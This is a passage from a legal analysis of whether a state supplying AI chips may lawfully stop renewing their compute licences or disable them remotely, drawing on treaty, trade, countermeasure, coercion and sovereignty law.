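No state is known to have promised another a supply of compute licences. The closest precedent is probably the American promise to fuel the Tarapur Atomic Power Station, two General Electric reactors in western India. The two governments signed a thirty-year agreement in August 1963. According to *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (1971), a circular from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United States promised to sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed, up to a net total of 14,500 kilograms of uranium-235. In return, India would run the station only on American fuel and on material produced from it.

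India owned the fuel once it had paid, just as the companies in the running case own their chips. But the agreement prevented India from building up a large reserve by limiting its stock to one full load for the station plus whatever both governments thought necessary for continuous operation. An owner whose chips can store only one or two compute licences is in a similar position.

Under Article V of the agreement, American companies could supply other equipment, subject to both governments' licence requirements. Article II, which covered fuel, left the delivery terms to a later contract but did not make supply subject to licences. India could therefore argue that the United States had kept the right to refuse licences for spare parts but had given it up for uranium.

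India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974. Four years later the US Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which barred nuclear exports, after a grace period, to any country that did not open all its civil nuclear facilities to international inspection. India accepted inspection at Tarapur but not at the facilities it had developed itself.

Fuel shipments did not stop as soon as the act became law. Carter (1978) authorised one a few weeks later in *Executive Order 12055*. In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear exports, declined to approve two more, and the president overrode it in June. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, Carter (1980) told Congress that sending the fuel, nearly 40 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, would avoid an Indian claim that the United States had broken the agreement. India might otherwise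 have considered itself free to reprocess its used fuel, extracting plutonium that can be used in bombs.

At a U.S. Senate hearing that month, Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher argued against refusing "to fulfill our obligations under the supply agreement". He added that, as far as the US government knew, India had kept its side. A member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had warned that India would consider itself released by any halt, "or perhaps even lapse", in supply. By that account, India would treat a failure to deliver the same way as a refusal.

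By April 1981 only one of the two shipments had arrived. Foreign Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao complained in a debate in India's lower house that some delays "almost amount to default" (Lok Sabha, *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement*, 1981). He also said that a 1978 American law could not apply retroactively to a 1963 agreement. American officials had replied that their own legislation bound them, and had suggested ending the agreement by consent. India had the better legal argument about the legislation, since a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse a failure to perform a treaty.

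The two governments reached a compromise before anyone had to rule on the question. In July 1982 the United States proposed that France supply the fuel instead, with the 1963 agreement otherwise unchanged. Narasimha Rao told the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, that India had never wanted to break the agreement because parts of it benefited India (*Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant*, 1982). French fuel arrived in May 1983. Two months later, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Shultz pledges India parts for A-unit if it needs them* (1983), the United States also promised safety-related reactor parts if India could not buy them elsewhere.

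No court decided whether the United States had broken its promise, and Washington had its own reason to keep the agreement in force, which also restricted what India did with the used fuel. Still, the Carter administration described the supply as an obligation and did not claim that a state may stop selling uranium whenever it likes.

If a treaty had promised the user state monthly compute licences for ten years, the agency could not defend a lapse by saying that it had merely done nothing, or that its legislature had since forbidden renewals. A substitute supplier would also be harder to arrange than for reactor fuel. A reactor can run on suitable French uranium, but a chip accepts only licences signed with the right key, so the supplier state would have to share that key or have the chips' firmware changed.

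### A friendship treaty and parts for airliners

A treaty can restrict how a government uses its licensing powers without mentioning compute or nuclear fuel. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran and announced that American sanctions would return, which included revoking licences to sell Iran passenger aircraft and parts. On 16 July Iran sued the United States in the International Court of Justice under their 1955 Treaty of Amity, which protected commerce between the two countries and limited export restrictions that singled out the other party.

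On 3 October 2018 the court unanimously ordered the United States to remove the obstacles that its renewed sanctions placed on exports to Iran of medicines and medical devices, food and agricultural goods, and whatever was necessary for civil aviation safety, including spare parts, repairs and inspections. The United States also had to ensure that exporters received the necessary licences and that payments could go through. It had offered to use its best endeavours to have humanitarian and flight-safety requests considered quickly, but the court did not think this removed the danger.

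This is probably the closest an international court has come to imposing a duty to renew. The judges required a government to issue licences it might have preferred to withhold, partly so that aircraft already in Iran could keep flying safely. The supplier state therefore cannot assume that such treaties don't constrain its export policy.

But the order was provisional. To make it, the court had to find that Iran's claimed rights were plausible and that waiting for a final judgment risked irreparable harm. It did not find that the sanctions breached the treaty, and its 2021 judgment on jurisdiction left that question open. The treaty also had an exception for essential security interests, which the court thought might cover some of the measures. The order left the sanctions in place except for goods and services needed for health, food and flight safety.

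A user state with a similar treaty might therefore obtain licences for the chips that hospitals or air traffic controllers depend on, but not for chips that train commercial models. The order might also come too late. Iran waited 79 days for its order, and any 30-day compute licence in force when it applied would have expired more than a month earlier. On the day of the order, the United States announced that it was ending the treaty, which required a year's notice. If relations between two states break down, a duty to renew that rests on a friendship treaty may not last much longer.

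### Trade law and chips that have already left

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have a broader obligation under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). Article XI forbids restrictions on exports other than duties, taxes and similar charges, and it expressly covers restrictions imposed through export licences. Article I requires a member that grants an advantage to exports bound for one country to grant the same advantage to exports bound for every other member. A supplier state that renewed compute licences for its allies but not for the user state would appear to breach Article I, if the GATT applies to compute licences.

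It is doubtful that Article XI applies, because it concerns products on their way to another member's territory and the 100,000 chips arrived two years ago. The user state would have to argue that each new licence is itself a product, or that a built-in expiry date restricted the original export. WTO members have never agreed whether a digital file sent across a border is a good or a service. If it is a service, a different agreement applies, which mainly concerns how a country treats foreign suppliers in its own market.

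The supplier state compares refusing a licence to placing an embargo on a digital good. If the licence is a good, however, Article XI of the GATT may forbid the embargo. If it is only a permission to keep using someone else's machine, the GATT is less likely to prohibit the refusal, but the comparison with an embargo is much weaker.

Even if Article XI applied, the supplier state would invoke Article XXI, the essential security exception that Paust and Blaustein discussed. The exception applies in three listed situations, including trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment, and a time of war or other emergency in international relations.

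The United States has long maintained that each member decides for itself whether the exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that view in 2019, in a dispute over Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods in transit. It held that panels may review whether one of the listed situations exists, but found that one did and that Russia could rely on the exception. In 2022 other panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so those rulings never became binding.

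China has used these rules to challenge American controls on advanced chips. In December 2022 it requested consultations with the United States, the first stage of a WTO dispute (DS615). Among other claims, it alleged that the controls breached Articles I and XI. The United States replied that WTO dispute settlement was not suited to national security questions. In 2025 the case was still at the consultation stage, and no panel had been set up to rule on it.

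In the running case, the dispute is about a law that the user state is free to pass. That looks less like an essential security interest than the military uses of chips that Washington cites against China. Trade law could therefore give the user state a respectable claim if the GATT covers compute licences. But the supplier state could prevent a ruling from taking effect by appealing it, because there is no working appeal body.

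### Assurances outside a treaty

Governments that depend on another state's technology often ask for assurances when they cannot get a treaty. Airlines around the world navigate with Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites, which the US military operates. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one, so foreign users knew that the operator could alter the service without touching anything in their countries.

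In October 1994 the head of the US Federal Aviation Administration wrote to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport. He offered the civilian GPS signal to the world without direct charges for the foreseeable future, subject to the availability of funds, and promised at least six years' notice before ending it. The United States repeated the offer in 2007. ICAO's member states went further in 1998, when their assembly adopted a charter on satellite navigation. Under the charter, every state should have access to the services without discrimination, and a state that provides them must ensure they are continuous and reliable.

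The charter is an assembly resolution, which does not bind states as a treaty does. The same assembly asked for further work on a long-term legal framework, possibly a convention, which suggests some members wanted firmer guarantees. The American letter is more specific, but its condition about funds makes it harder to read as a binding commitment. Even so, governments accepted both and built air navigation around GPS.

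Six years is enough time to install other equipment or switch to another country's satellites, while a 30-day compute licence gives its user far less time. If the supplier state had promised six years' notice before it stopped renewing, the user state could probably base a stronger claim on that promise than on a general statement that the supplier was a reliable partner.

A state that was assured of renewal would first have to show that the assurance was binding. A state can bind itself by a public statement alone. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to repeated public declarations by its president and ministers that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. No other state had to accept or rely on the declarations, because the court found that France had meant to commit itself.

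In October 2018, the International Court of Justice rejected a similar argument from Bolivia by twelve votes to three. Bolivia had lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879, and it argued that decades of Chilean statements and diplomatic exchanges obliged Chile to negotiate Bolivian access to the Pacific. The court found that Chile had expressed a willingness to negotiate but had not accepted a duty to do so.

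A user state whose licences had arrived every month for two years would want to use two of Bolivia's arguments. One was *estoppel*, which prevents a state from going back on a representation that another state has relied on. The court required that the representation be clear, and that relying on it had either harmed the state that relied on it or benefited the state that made it. Bolivia had not shown such reliance.

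The user state could show reliance more easily, since hospitals and banks built services on the chips. It would have difficulty showing a representation that renewals would continue. The agency's twenty-four renewals show only that it was willing to renew on those occasions, and each licence stated that it would end in 30 days. A minister's letter promising renewals for the working life of the chips would be much better evidence. It would also help if the letter were addressed to the user state's government, because the companies' reliance does not automatically count as their government's.

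Bolivia also argued that it had a legitimate expectation. Investors sometimes win arbitral awards on that ground when a treaty promises them fair and equitable treatment, but the court held that those awards do not establish a general principle that expectations create obligations between states. A user state therefore cannot establish a duty to renew just by proving that everyone expected two years of routine renewals to continue.

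### When the supplier could still excuse a breach

If a state has a duty to renew a licence, it must justify letting the licence lapse just as it would have to justify disabling the chips. The Dutch government's letter, which CCDCOE republished, describes countermeasures as "acts (or omissions)". For example, a state that withholds a payment it owes may have to justify this as a countermeasure, even though it has only kept its own money.

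Suppose the supplier state agrees by treaty to issue the user state monthly licences for ten years, and in exchange the user state promises never to train an AI model above an agreed size. The user state then trains a larger model in a data centre that holds 5,000 of the 100,000 chips. The supplier state wants to respond by withholding licences, or by sending an off-command if the chips support one.

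A supplier state that takes countermeasures acts at its own risk if no breach has occurred, although Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, notes a suggestion that good faith might reduce its responsibility. The original running case involves no breach, so if a treaty promised renewal in that case, letting the licence lapse and actively disabling the chips would both be unlawful, however much notice the supplier state gave.

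Dias argues that a countermeasure may end a breach directly, for example by disabling computers used in an unlawful cyber operation, instead of pressuring the responsible state to comply. On that view, the supplier state could stop the 5,000 chips to stop the training run, without waiting for the user state to give in.

It is open to dispute how strictly customary law requires a state to demand compliance, announce its countermeasure and offer to negotiate before taking it. Dias reports that the United States, commenting on the International Law Commission's drafts, regarded the conditions other than necessity and proportionality as "far from clear". The Netherlands accepts that a state may skip the announcement if it must act immediately to protect its rights and prevent further damage.

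A lapse leaves time for these steps, because the chips keep running until their licences expire. The agency could announce on day 1 that it will not renew and spend up to 29 days negotiating. That delay is a drawback if the training run will finish in a week, or if the owner has three months of licences in storage. An off-command works at once, so it is better suited to an emergency. Otherwise, the supplier state would have to announce the command and wait before sending it.

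The response must also be proportionate to the injury. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case of 1997, Hungary had abandoned its part of a joint dam project on the Danube, and Czechoslovakia responded by diverting most of the river's water at the border. The International Court of Justice accepted that Hungary had broken its treaty but held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river. Stopping all 100,000 chips because of a violation involving 5,000 could also be disproportionate.

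Whether a response is proportionate depends on more than money. In the *Air Services* arbitration of 1978, France had stopped an American airline from changing to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States planned to bar some French flights to Los Angeles in response. The tribunal considered the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses, and did not find the American response clearly disproportionate. A supplier state could argue that secretly training a banned model threatens the whole treaty. That might justify stopping more than 5,000 chips, but it would hardly justify stopping the ones in hospitals.

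Letting licences lapse and sending an off-command can be equally proportionate. Under Petrie's offline licensing, each licence works on one chip, so the agency can withhold 5,000 licences and issue the other 95,000. An off-command can be just as selective if it names individual chips, but a single command that works on every chip would stop them all. A lapse may be less precise than an off-command in some systems, for example where one licence covers a whole data centre that also stores a hospital's records.

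Letting a licence lapse has a modest advantage in reversibility, because the agency can always sign another. An off-command that only paused the chips would be just as reversible, but the supplier state would struggle to justify one that erased firmware or burned out a fuse when a pause would have been enough. The lost month of computing cannot be recovered under either design, but this rules out neither, because the International Law Commission asks only that a state choose reversible measures where it can.

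Some obligations stay in force whatever the other side has done. A countermeasure may not involve the threat or use of force, breach fundamental human rights, violate humanitarian rules against reprisals, or disregard a *peremptory norm*, which is a rule no state may depart from, such as the ban on genocide. The supplier state must also respect diplomatic immunities and any dispute settlement procedure that binds both sides. If stopping chips would cut off emergency medical care, the state would first have to exempt those chips or give the hospitals time to move their work elsewhere, whether it planned to disable the chips or let their licences lapse.

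The excuse also applies only against the state that committed the breach. If companies from a third country rent some of the chips, and the supplier state has separately promised that country's government access by treaty, the supplier state remains responsible to that government.

Withholding licences breaches the promise to renew them. Sending a command to disable chips abroad may also violate the user state's sovereignty, which some governments treat as a separate wrong. A countermeasure can excuse that violation too, because it need not involve the same obligation that the user state originally breached. But a tribunal might count the intrusion when it assesses whether the countermeasure was proportionate.

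### Suspending the treaty instead

The supplier state has another option if the user state has broken the treaty that contains the promise. Dias lists suspending a treaty for *material breach* separately from countermeasures. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines a material breach as an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, such a breach lets the other party suspend or end the treaty, wholly or in part.

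Secretly training a banned model would probably qualify, because the user state would have broken the promise it gave in exchange for licences. Filing a report a week late would not qualify, and neither would breaching an unrelated agreement, although that breach could support a countermeasure.

Tarapur shows how much can depend on this threshold. The 1963 agreement's own suspension clause applied if India failed to comply with its guarantees or the inspection rules and did not correct the failure within a reasonable time. Christopher told the Senate that India had so far kept its obligations, so the administration had little basis for using the clause.

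*Tarapur*, written about 1984 by the Wisconsin Project, an advocacy group, argued that India was already in breach because it claimed that it could use the plutonium as it wished after 1993, and that the United States could therefore suspend deliveries through France until India gave assurances. The group's *Stopping the Indian Bomb* similarly argued that Canada had been entitled to suspend its nuclear supply after India's 1974 nuclear test.

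The Canadian argument is the stronger one if the test violated India's guarantee of peaceful use, as the group believed. At Tarapur the two governments disagreed about what the agreement would require nine years later, and a state that defends its own reading of a treaty has not clearly repudiated it. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* the International Court of Justice also held that Hungary had ended the treaty too early, because it gave notice before Czechoslovakia had diverted the river.

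Before a supplier suspends a treaty, the Vienna Convention requires it to give written notice and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. During those months the agency would have to issue about three more rounds of 30-day licences. If the user state objects, the two states must seek a peaceful settlement. If the treaty has many parties, one supplier can usually suspend it alone only if the breach specially affects that supplier, or if the treaty is of a kind where one party's breach radically changes the position of all the others. Lawyers often give disarmament treaties as an example of this second kind, and a treaty limiting AI training might be another.

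The two routes treat a lapse and an off-command differently, as the table shows.

| | Countermeasure | Suspension for material breach |
|---|---|---|
| What the user state must have done | Breached any obligation it owes the supplier state | Breached an essential provision of the same treaty, or repudiated it |
| Legal effect | The promise to renew still applies, but the supplier has an excuse for breaking it | The promise to renew stops applying |
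| Letting licences lapse | Allowed if it meets all the conditions | Allowed, unless another obligation requires renewal |
| Sending an off-command | Allowed if it meets all the conditions and does not amount to force | Not covered, if a separate rule forbids acting on the chips |
| The user state's own promises under the treaty | Continue | Stop applying, as far as the supplier has suspended them |

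If the supplier state suspends the treaty, it no longer has to renew the licences, which is the position premise 3 assumed. It can then let them expire without meeting the conditions for countermeasures. But suspension gives it no new permission to send commands to machines in another country, because the general prohibitions on acting there do not come from the treaty. The choice between letting licences expire and sending an off-command therefore matters more under suspension than under the law of countermeasures.

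Suspension can also release the user state from its own promises. If the supplier state suspends the whole treaty, the user state no longer has to limit its training runs or admit inspectors while the suspension lasts. If the supplier state suspends only the clause on licences, the user state might still argue, as India did, that its own obligations depended on the supply. Carter sent the fuel in 1980 partly to avoid that argument. At the time, India held more than 200 tons of American fuel.

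## Whether refusing renewal can be coercion

Even if nobody has promised the user state any licences, the supplier state must show that a lapse does not breach the ban on intervention, which protects every state even without a treaty. Intervention means coercion over a matter in the target's reserved domain, such as the law that the user state plans to pass. Premise 4 assumes that withholding something cannot be coercion if no other rule required the supplier to provide it. Governments and scholars disagree about this, largely because they have never agreed on what coercion is.

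### Whether an omission can coerce

The definition of coercion most helpful to the supplier state comes from the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017), a group of experts' account of how international law applies to cyber operations. Milanovic (2023) quotes it in *Revisiting Coercion as an Element of Prohibited Intervention in International Law*: "an affirmative act designed to deprive another State of its freedom of choice". On a literal reading, an agency that merely stops signing licences performs no affirmative act. But the experts were writing about cyber operations, which always involve someone doing something to a computer, so the phrase is weak evidence that they meant to exclude omissions. The manual also does not bind states.

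In the letter that CCDCOE republished, the Dutch government's definition of coercion mentions only omissions by the target state. The government adds that the aim must be to change the target's behaviour, but it does not specify whether the coercing state has to act.

Denmark took a similar view in 2023. It accepts that measures short of force can be coercive, but only if the state using them intends a decisive effect on a matter reserved to the target state. Persuasion, criticism and public diplomacy are not enough. By this standard, whether a lapse was coercive would depend mainly on what the supplier state intended and how badly the user state needed the chips.

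The clearest support for treating an omission as coercion is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675* (2023), which allows the EU to respond to economic pressure from other countries. Under Article 2, a country engages in economic coercion when it interferes in the legitimate sovereign choices of the EU or a member state by applying or threatening a measure affecting trade or investment to make them adopt, change or abandon a particular act. Article 3 defines such a measure as "any action or omission" attributable to that country. The legislators kept the reference to omissions from an earlier draft. If the user state were an EU member, the European Commission could therefore examine a refusal to renew without first deciding whether it was an act or an omission.

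A finding of economic coercion under the regulation would not by itself mean that the supplier state had broken international law. The EU may suspend its own international obligations in response only where the coercion is also an internationally wrongful act. According to the preamble, coercion is wrongful when a country seeks something the target is free to refuse and the pressure reaches a certain threshold, which depends on the aims and the means. The regulation therefore supports the view that an omission can be coercive, but the user state would still have to show that the refusal to renew was coercive.

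In many cases the supplier state will have done more than withhold licences. If a minister tells the user state that renewals will stop unless it drops the law, that threat is an affirmative act, even under the Tallinn definition, and the lapse at the end of the month only carries it out.

### Demands and blackmail

Milanovic, an editor of the Tallinn Manual's next edition, argues that the word "coercion" covers two kinds of conduct. In *coercion as extortion*, a state makes a demand and threatens harm, which it may then inflict, to make the target change its mind. In *coercion as control*, a state takes away the target's ability to carry out its choice. For example, a foreign government that secretly alters the vote count in an election takes away the voters' choice without making any demand, and the target may not even know what has happened.

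Extortion does not have to succeed to count as coercion. Milanovic would include a threat that the target resists, and even a bluff, provided that the target reasonably believed it. He quotes the general counsel of the US Defense Department, who warned in 2023 that a rule requiring success would give resilient states less protection. A user state could therefore complain of coercion whether it kept its law and bought other chips or gave in before any licence expired.

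Whether the threatened harm must itself be unlawful is harder to decide. Milanovic compares the problem to blackmail, where threatening to do something lawful, such as revealing an affair, becomes a crime when combined with a demand for money. By analogy, the supplier state may be free to stop renewing licences and to ask for the law's repeal, but not to make renewal depend on repeal.

National laws do not forbid every threat of this kind. A union leader may threaten a strike to get better pay for the workers, but not to get a bribe. English law punishes a demand with menaces only if it is unwarranted, and the German test is whether the threat is reprehensible given its purpose. So it matters how the demand relates to the threat. A supplier state that withheld licences until the user state stopped smugglers from reselling the chips would be using the licences for the purpose that writers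 on export controls propose. If it withheld them over a disputed law that had nothing to do with chips, the refusal would look much more like blackmail.

The analogy is imperfect because legislatures made blackmail a crime and let courts excuse justified threats, but no legislature has done this for states. The UN General Assembly's 1970 Declaration on Friendly Relations bans intervention "for any reason whatever". If every demand backed by lawful pressure were coercive, the ban would cover much ordinary diplomacy and trade sanctions against a government that was abusing its own people. Milanovic thinks this is why many governments deny that sanctions are coercive at all.

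The supplier state could also describe its proposal as an offer of new licences in return for repeal. Helal (2019), in *On Coercion in International Law*, reports that scholars disagree about whether offers can coerce. Some argue that only the fear of harm can coerce, while others argue that an offer too good to refuse also restricts freedom. For compute licences, whether a refusal is a threat or a withheld offer depends on the baseline. A refusal makes the user state worse off than it was during two years of steady renewals, but takes away nothing that the licences promised. The supplier state can rely on the licence terms, as it did in arguing that a lapse is an omission, but a government whose hospitals are about to lose their computing power will feel much the same pressure either way.

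### How serious the harm must be

Milanovic discusses three possible thresholds for coercion as extortion. The narrowest covers only force, threats of force, support for armed rebels, and any other conduct that states have specifically agreed to treat as coercive. States have not agreed to treat sanctions this way, so economic pressure would not be intervention. State practice favours this view, because governments constantly impose sanctions and maintain that they are lawful. The International Court of Justice also supported it in 1986, when it declined to treat American economic measures against Nicaragua as intervention.

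But the European Union accepts that the 1970 declaration's condemnation of economic coercion is customary law. A fixed list would also be slow to cover new methods. For example, most states have not published a view on cyber interference in elections, although nearly all that have regard some forms of it as intervention.

Western governments, which long resisted describing economic pressure as unlawful, now condemn it more readily. According to *United States Seeks to Counter China's Economic Coercion*, G7 leaders called on all countries in May 2023 to refrain from economic coercion. That June, the United States and five allies, including Japan and Australia, issued a joint declaration against the practice. But governments can call for restraint without saying that the law already requires it. Székely (2024), in *Export Restrictions in the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Computing*,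 finds it unclear both whether export controls on these technologies are economic coercion and whether international law prohibits such coercion.

The rights-based threshold most clearly favours a lapse. Under it, pressure is coercive only if the supplier state threatens or commits a wrong against the user state or its nationals. In the running case nothing entitles the user state to another licence, so the agency can threaten to stop renewing without threatening a wrong. An off-command, however, would violate the user state's sovereignty, at least on the Dutch view. If the supplier state threatened to send one unless the user state dropped its law, the threat alone would be intervention.

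This difference between the two designs is smaller for governments that share the British view of sovereignty, because an off-command might not breach a separate right either. Milanovic's version of this threshold also covers measures that violate the human rights of the target's population, for example by harming their health. A lapse that interrupted hospital patients' care might therefore qualify, although governments dispute how far they owe human rights duties to people abroad.

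The third threshold depends on how severe the harm is, whether or not it is otherwise lawful. The supplier state gains little from choosing expiry, because the same 100,000 chips stop under either design. The 30 days before the licences run out might give hospitals time to move their work, but an off-command sent after 30 days' warning would give them the same time. The user state's dependence on the chips also matters. Milanovic notes that the same threat could be grave for a tiny country like San Marino and trivial for the United States. Two years of building services on the chips would therefore strengthen the user state's case, although they would not create a duty to renew.

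Milanovic thinks that causing severe harm should count as coercion even if the act is otherwise lawful. He acknowledges that this test is vague and could cover hard bargaining, such as Greece's long obstruction of Macedonia's efforts to join the EU and NATO in a dispute over the country's name, so he would set the threshold high. Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom have all referred to scale, effects or economic damage when discussing coercion, and the EU regulation's criteria include the intensity, duration and magnitude of the pressure. But the three governments were discussing cyber operations, in which a state acts rather than declines to renew something. A court that applied the severity test to a lapse would also have to explain why stopping chips differs from the embargo in the 1986 case. The supplier state therefore probably has the better argument under existing law, but no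 court has ruled on facts like these.

Helal's approach gives a result close to that of the rights-based threshold. He defines intervention as the pursuit of unlawful ends by unlawful means, so a state that uses only lawful measures is persuading, not coercing. He rejects tests based on impact partly because it is hard to prove why a government changed course. He adds that under some of these tests, an ultimatum would stop being coercive if the target rejected it, as Serbia did with Austria-Hungary's in 1914. That is a good objection to requiring success, but not to Milanovic's severity test, which has no such requirement.

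Helal's account is less favourable to a supplier state that lets some licences lapse and also disables chips. He treats intervention as a *composite breach*, a single violation made up of several acts that serve one purpose. In his view, the International Court of Justice should have judged the American embargo together with the arming of the contras, because both belonged to one campaign against Nicaragua. Suppose most owners in the running case have no licences in reserve, but a few have stored three months' worth. The agency lets the first group's licences lapse and sends an off-command to the second group's chips. If the command is unlawful and the aim is to make the user state drop its law, Helal would treat the lapse as part of the same breach.

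Helal also accepts that a composite breach can in general consist entirely of lawful acts, so it is not obvious why intervention should need at least one unlawful act. His reason seems to be that the ban on intervention would otherwise forbid the ordinary pressure that states cannot avoid putting on one another. That limit is sensible in practice, but the ban then adds little to the rules that the state has already broken.

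### Four reasons for refusing to renew

Even severe coercion is not intervention if it concerns something that the target has no right to decide for itself. The matters a state may decide for itself, called its reserved domain, include any on which international law leaves it some discretion. This domain is wide, but it does not include breaking the state's international obligations. Milanovic would use this limit to separate acceptable pressure from intervention, rather than deny that effective sanctions are coercive.

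The table applies these ideas to four versions of the running case. In all four, no treaty guarantees the licences, and the off-command pauses the chips without causing damage that might amount to force.

| Why renewal stops | Is a free choice at stake? | Is the lapse intervention? | Would an off-command change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier ends the programme and makes no demand | Not as a target of pressure | No | No, though it may violate sovereignty |
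| The user state refuses to change its foreign policy | Yes | Only under the severity threshold | Yes under the rights-based threshold, if it violates sovereignty |
| The user state breaks an AI treaty | No, if the treaty leaves it no discretion | No | No, though it may need to qualify as a countermeasure |
| The supplier wants to make AI training impossible | Yes, unless a treaty limits training | Unsettled | Perhaps, because the supplier plainly acts |

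An agency that stops renewing licences because the programme costs too much is not making a demand. The damage could be enormous, but the supplier state is not using it to obtain anything or to block any decision. The original running case is less clear, because the two governments had fallen out over a law. A state can threaten without saying so. Russian officials denied threatening Ukraine until the invasion of February 2022, although the troops on the border made the threat plain. If the licences stopped a week after the supplier state's ambassador objected to the law, a court might infer a demand, especially if the agency offered to resume renewals once the law was gone.

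Suppose the supplier state will renew only if the user state leaves a military alliance. The International Court of Justice has named foreign policy as a matter that states decide freely, so the only question is whether the pressure is coercive. The same is true if the supplier state demands that the user state stop buying a rival country's chips. Milanovic discusses the first Trump administration's pressure on other governments to keep equipment from the Chinese company Huawei out of their 5G networks, and he has no doubt that choosing a supplier belongs to the reserved domain.

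**An existing treaty obligation.** Suppose the user state has promised by treaty not to train AI models above an agreed size. It breaks the promise, and the supplier state says it will issue no licences until the user state complies. Helal's example of North Korea supports the supplier state. No general rule forbids states to have nuclear weapons, and North Korea has left the treaty that forbade it to have them, but UN Security Council resolutions still oblige it to give them up. In Helal's view, demanding that it do so therefore does not intrude on its reserved domain. By contrast, a user state that lawfully left the AI treaty would again be free to train large models, unless another rule forbade it.

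The supplier state must ask only for what the treaty requires. If the treaty calls for inspections but lets the user state choose the inspectors, the supplier state cannot insist on its own inspectors. The 2017 demands on Qatar included closing Al Jazeera, which Qatar was free to keep open, and ending its alleged support for terrorist organisations, which it might already have had a duty to do. The supplier state bears the risk of misreading the treaty, because a court would decide for itself what the user state owed.

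Critics could object that this lets powerful states enforce the law themselves, even with disproportionate pressure. Milanovic replies that a measure which breaches other rules, such as those on sovereignty, trade and human rights, must still qualify as a countermeasure. That reply works for an off-command but is much weaker for a lapse that breaches no other rule, because the supplier state could stop all 100,000 chips over a report filed one day late without meeting any test of proportionality.

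If the supplier state refuses renewal to make training impossible, it does not care whether the user state changes its mind, because the user state cannot train the model without chips. Only coercion as control could cover this. Milanovic describes that as an action that deprives the target of control over its own affairs, and most of his examples involve acting inside the other country, by funding rebels, hacking an election or making arrests there without permission. A supplier state that withholds licences can argue that it has not acted inside the user state and that the user state remains free to train models on other chips.

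Another of his examples shows that the supplier state cannot rely entirely on having acted within its own territory. Many lawyers regard it as intervention to recognise a breakaway region as a state too early, and a government can do that with a declaration made at home. The supplier state could likewise intervene by withholding licences at home, if this removes the user state's ability to carry out its AI policy and is aimed at that policy. If the agency merely wants to stop one private company, the ban on intervention does not apply, because it protects only states.

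The US Defense Department's general counsel has objected that if loss of control were enough by itself to establish intervention, even an unintended disruption could qualify. That objection has less force here because the supplier state intends to stop the training. Milanovic raises the closest real example, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and leaves open whether they are severe enough to count. Those restrictions mainly limit what China can buy or build in future. Refusing to renew would also shut down chips that the user state's companies already own, so it is a stronger candidate for intervention.

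The supplier state might say it refused because the planned model was dangerous. Under the EU regulation, the Commission and the Council would have to consider whether the supplier state was acting on a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, such as peace and security. The customary ban has no such exception. A treaty limiting large training runs would give the supplier state a better answer, because a user state that had accepted the limit would no longer be free to exceed it.

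## Sovereignty and the use of force

A state can violate another's sovereignty, or use force against it, without demanding anything, so a lapse could be unlawful even if it is not coercive. Premise 4 holds only if the lapse breaks neither rule. On the more convincing reading it breaks neither, mainly because nothing enters the user state when the chips stop. The hardest case is a lapse that the agency knows will kill people.

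### Whether sovereignty is a separate rule

In a letter republished by CCDCOE, the Dutch government argues that sovereignty is a separate rule. It cites the 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment, in which the International Court of Justice found that the United States had breached its duty not to violate another state's sovereignty. Suella Braverman, then the British attorney general, disagreed in 2022, saying that the general concept of sovereignty gives no clear basis for a cyber rule that goes further than the ban on intervention. By 2024, according to Visek, more than thirty states had published positions on cyber operations, and only the United Kingdom denied that a separate rule exists. The United States was still studying when a cyber operation violates sovereignty.

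The dispute matters most for the off-command. Schmitt and Vihul, in *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, point out that cyber operations rarely reach the thresholds for intervention or force, so sovereignty is usually the only rule they might breach. On the British view, an off-command that carried no demand and hurt nobody would not breach sovereignty or the prohibitions on intervention and the use of force.

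*Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber*, by Corn and Taylor, who had both worked as lawyers for the US military, gives the fullest defence of something like the British position. They argue that states have applied sovereignty differently in each domain. Any unauthorised flight through another state's airspace is a serious violation, but ships may often cross its territorial waters without permission, and satellites may pass overhead freely. States also spy on one another's territory, and international law does not forbid spying as such. Corn and Taylor conclude that sovereignty is a principle behind other rules, and that states have not yet agreed on a rule for cyberspace.

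Schmitt and Vihul, who edited the Tallinn Manual, cite court cases in reply. After the explosions in the Corfu Channel, the British navy swept Albanian waters for mines without permission, and the International Court of Justice held that this violated Albania's sovereignty. In 2015 it reached the same conclusion about Nicaragua, which had dug channels and stationed troops on Costa Rican territory. Schmitt and Vihul stress that the court did not base either ruling on intervention or force. Corn and Taylor answer that such cases involved a substantial military presence or control of territory. The cases are therefore good evidence that a separate rule exists, but they offer little guidance on what a state may do remotely to a foreign computer.

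### What the Tallinn Manual's Rule 4 forbids

Under Rule 4 of the manual, a state must not conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. Lawfare's *Defend Forward and Sovereignty* does not object to that wording, since everyone accepts some rules that protect sovereignty. It criticises the commentary for treating sovereignty as a standalone prohibition.

The commentary gives two grounds for a violation: the degree to which an operation infringes the target's territorial integrity, and interference with, or usurpation of, government functions. The Dutch letter joins them with "and", as if a violation needed both, but Schmitt and Vihul treat either as enough.

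The manual's experts agreed that an operation violates territorial sovereignty if it causes physical damage or a loss of function that requires physical repair, such as replacing hard drives. They could not agree on whether milder effects do too.

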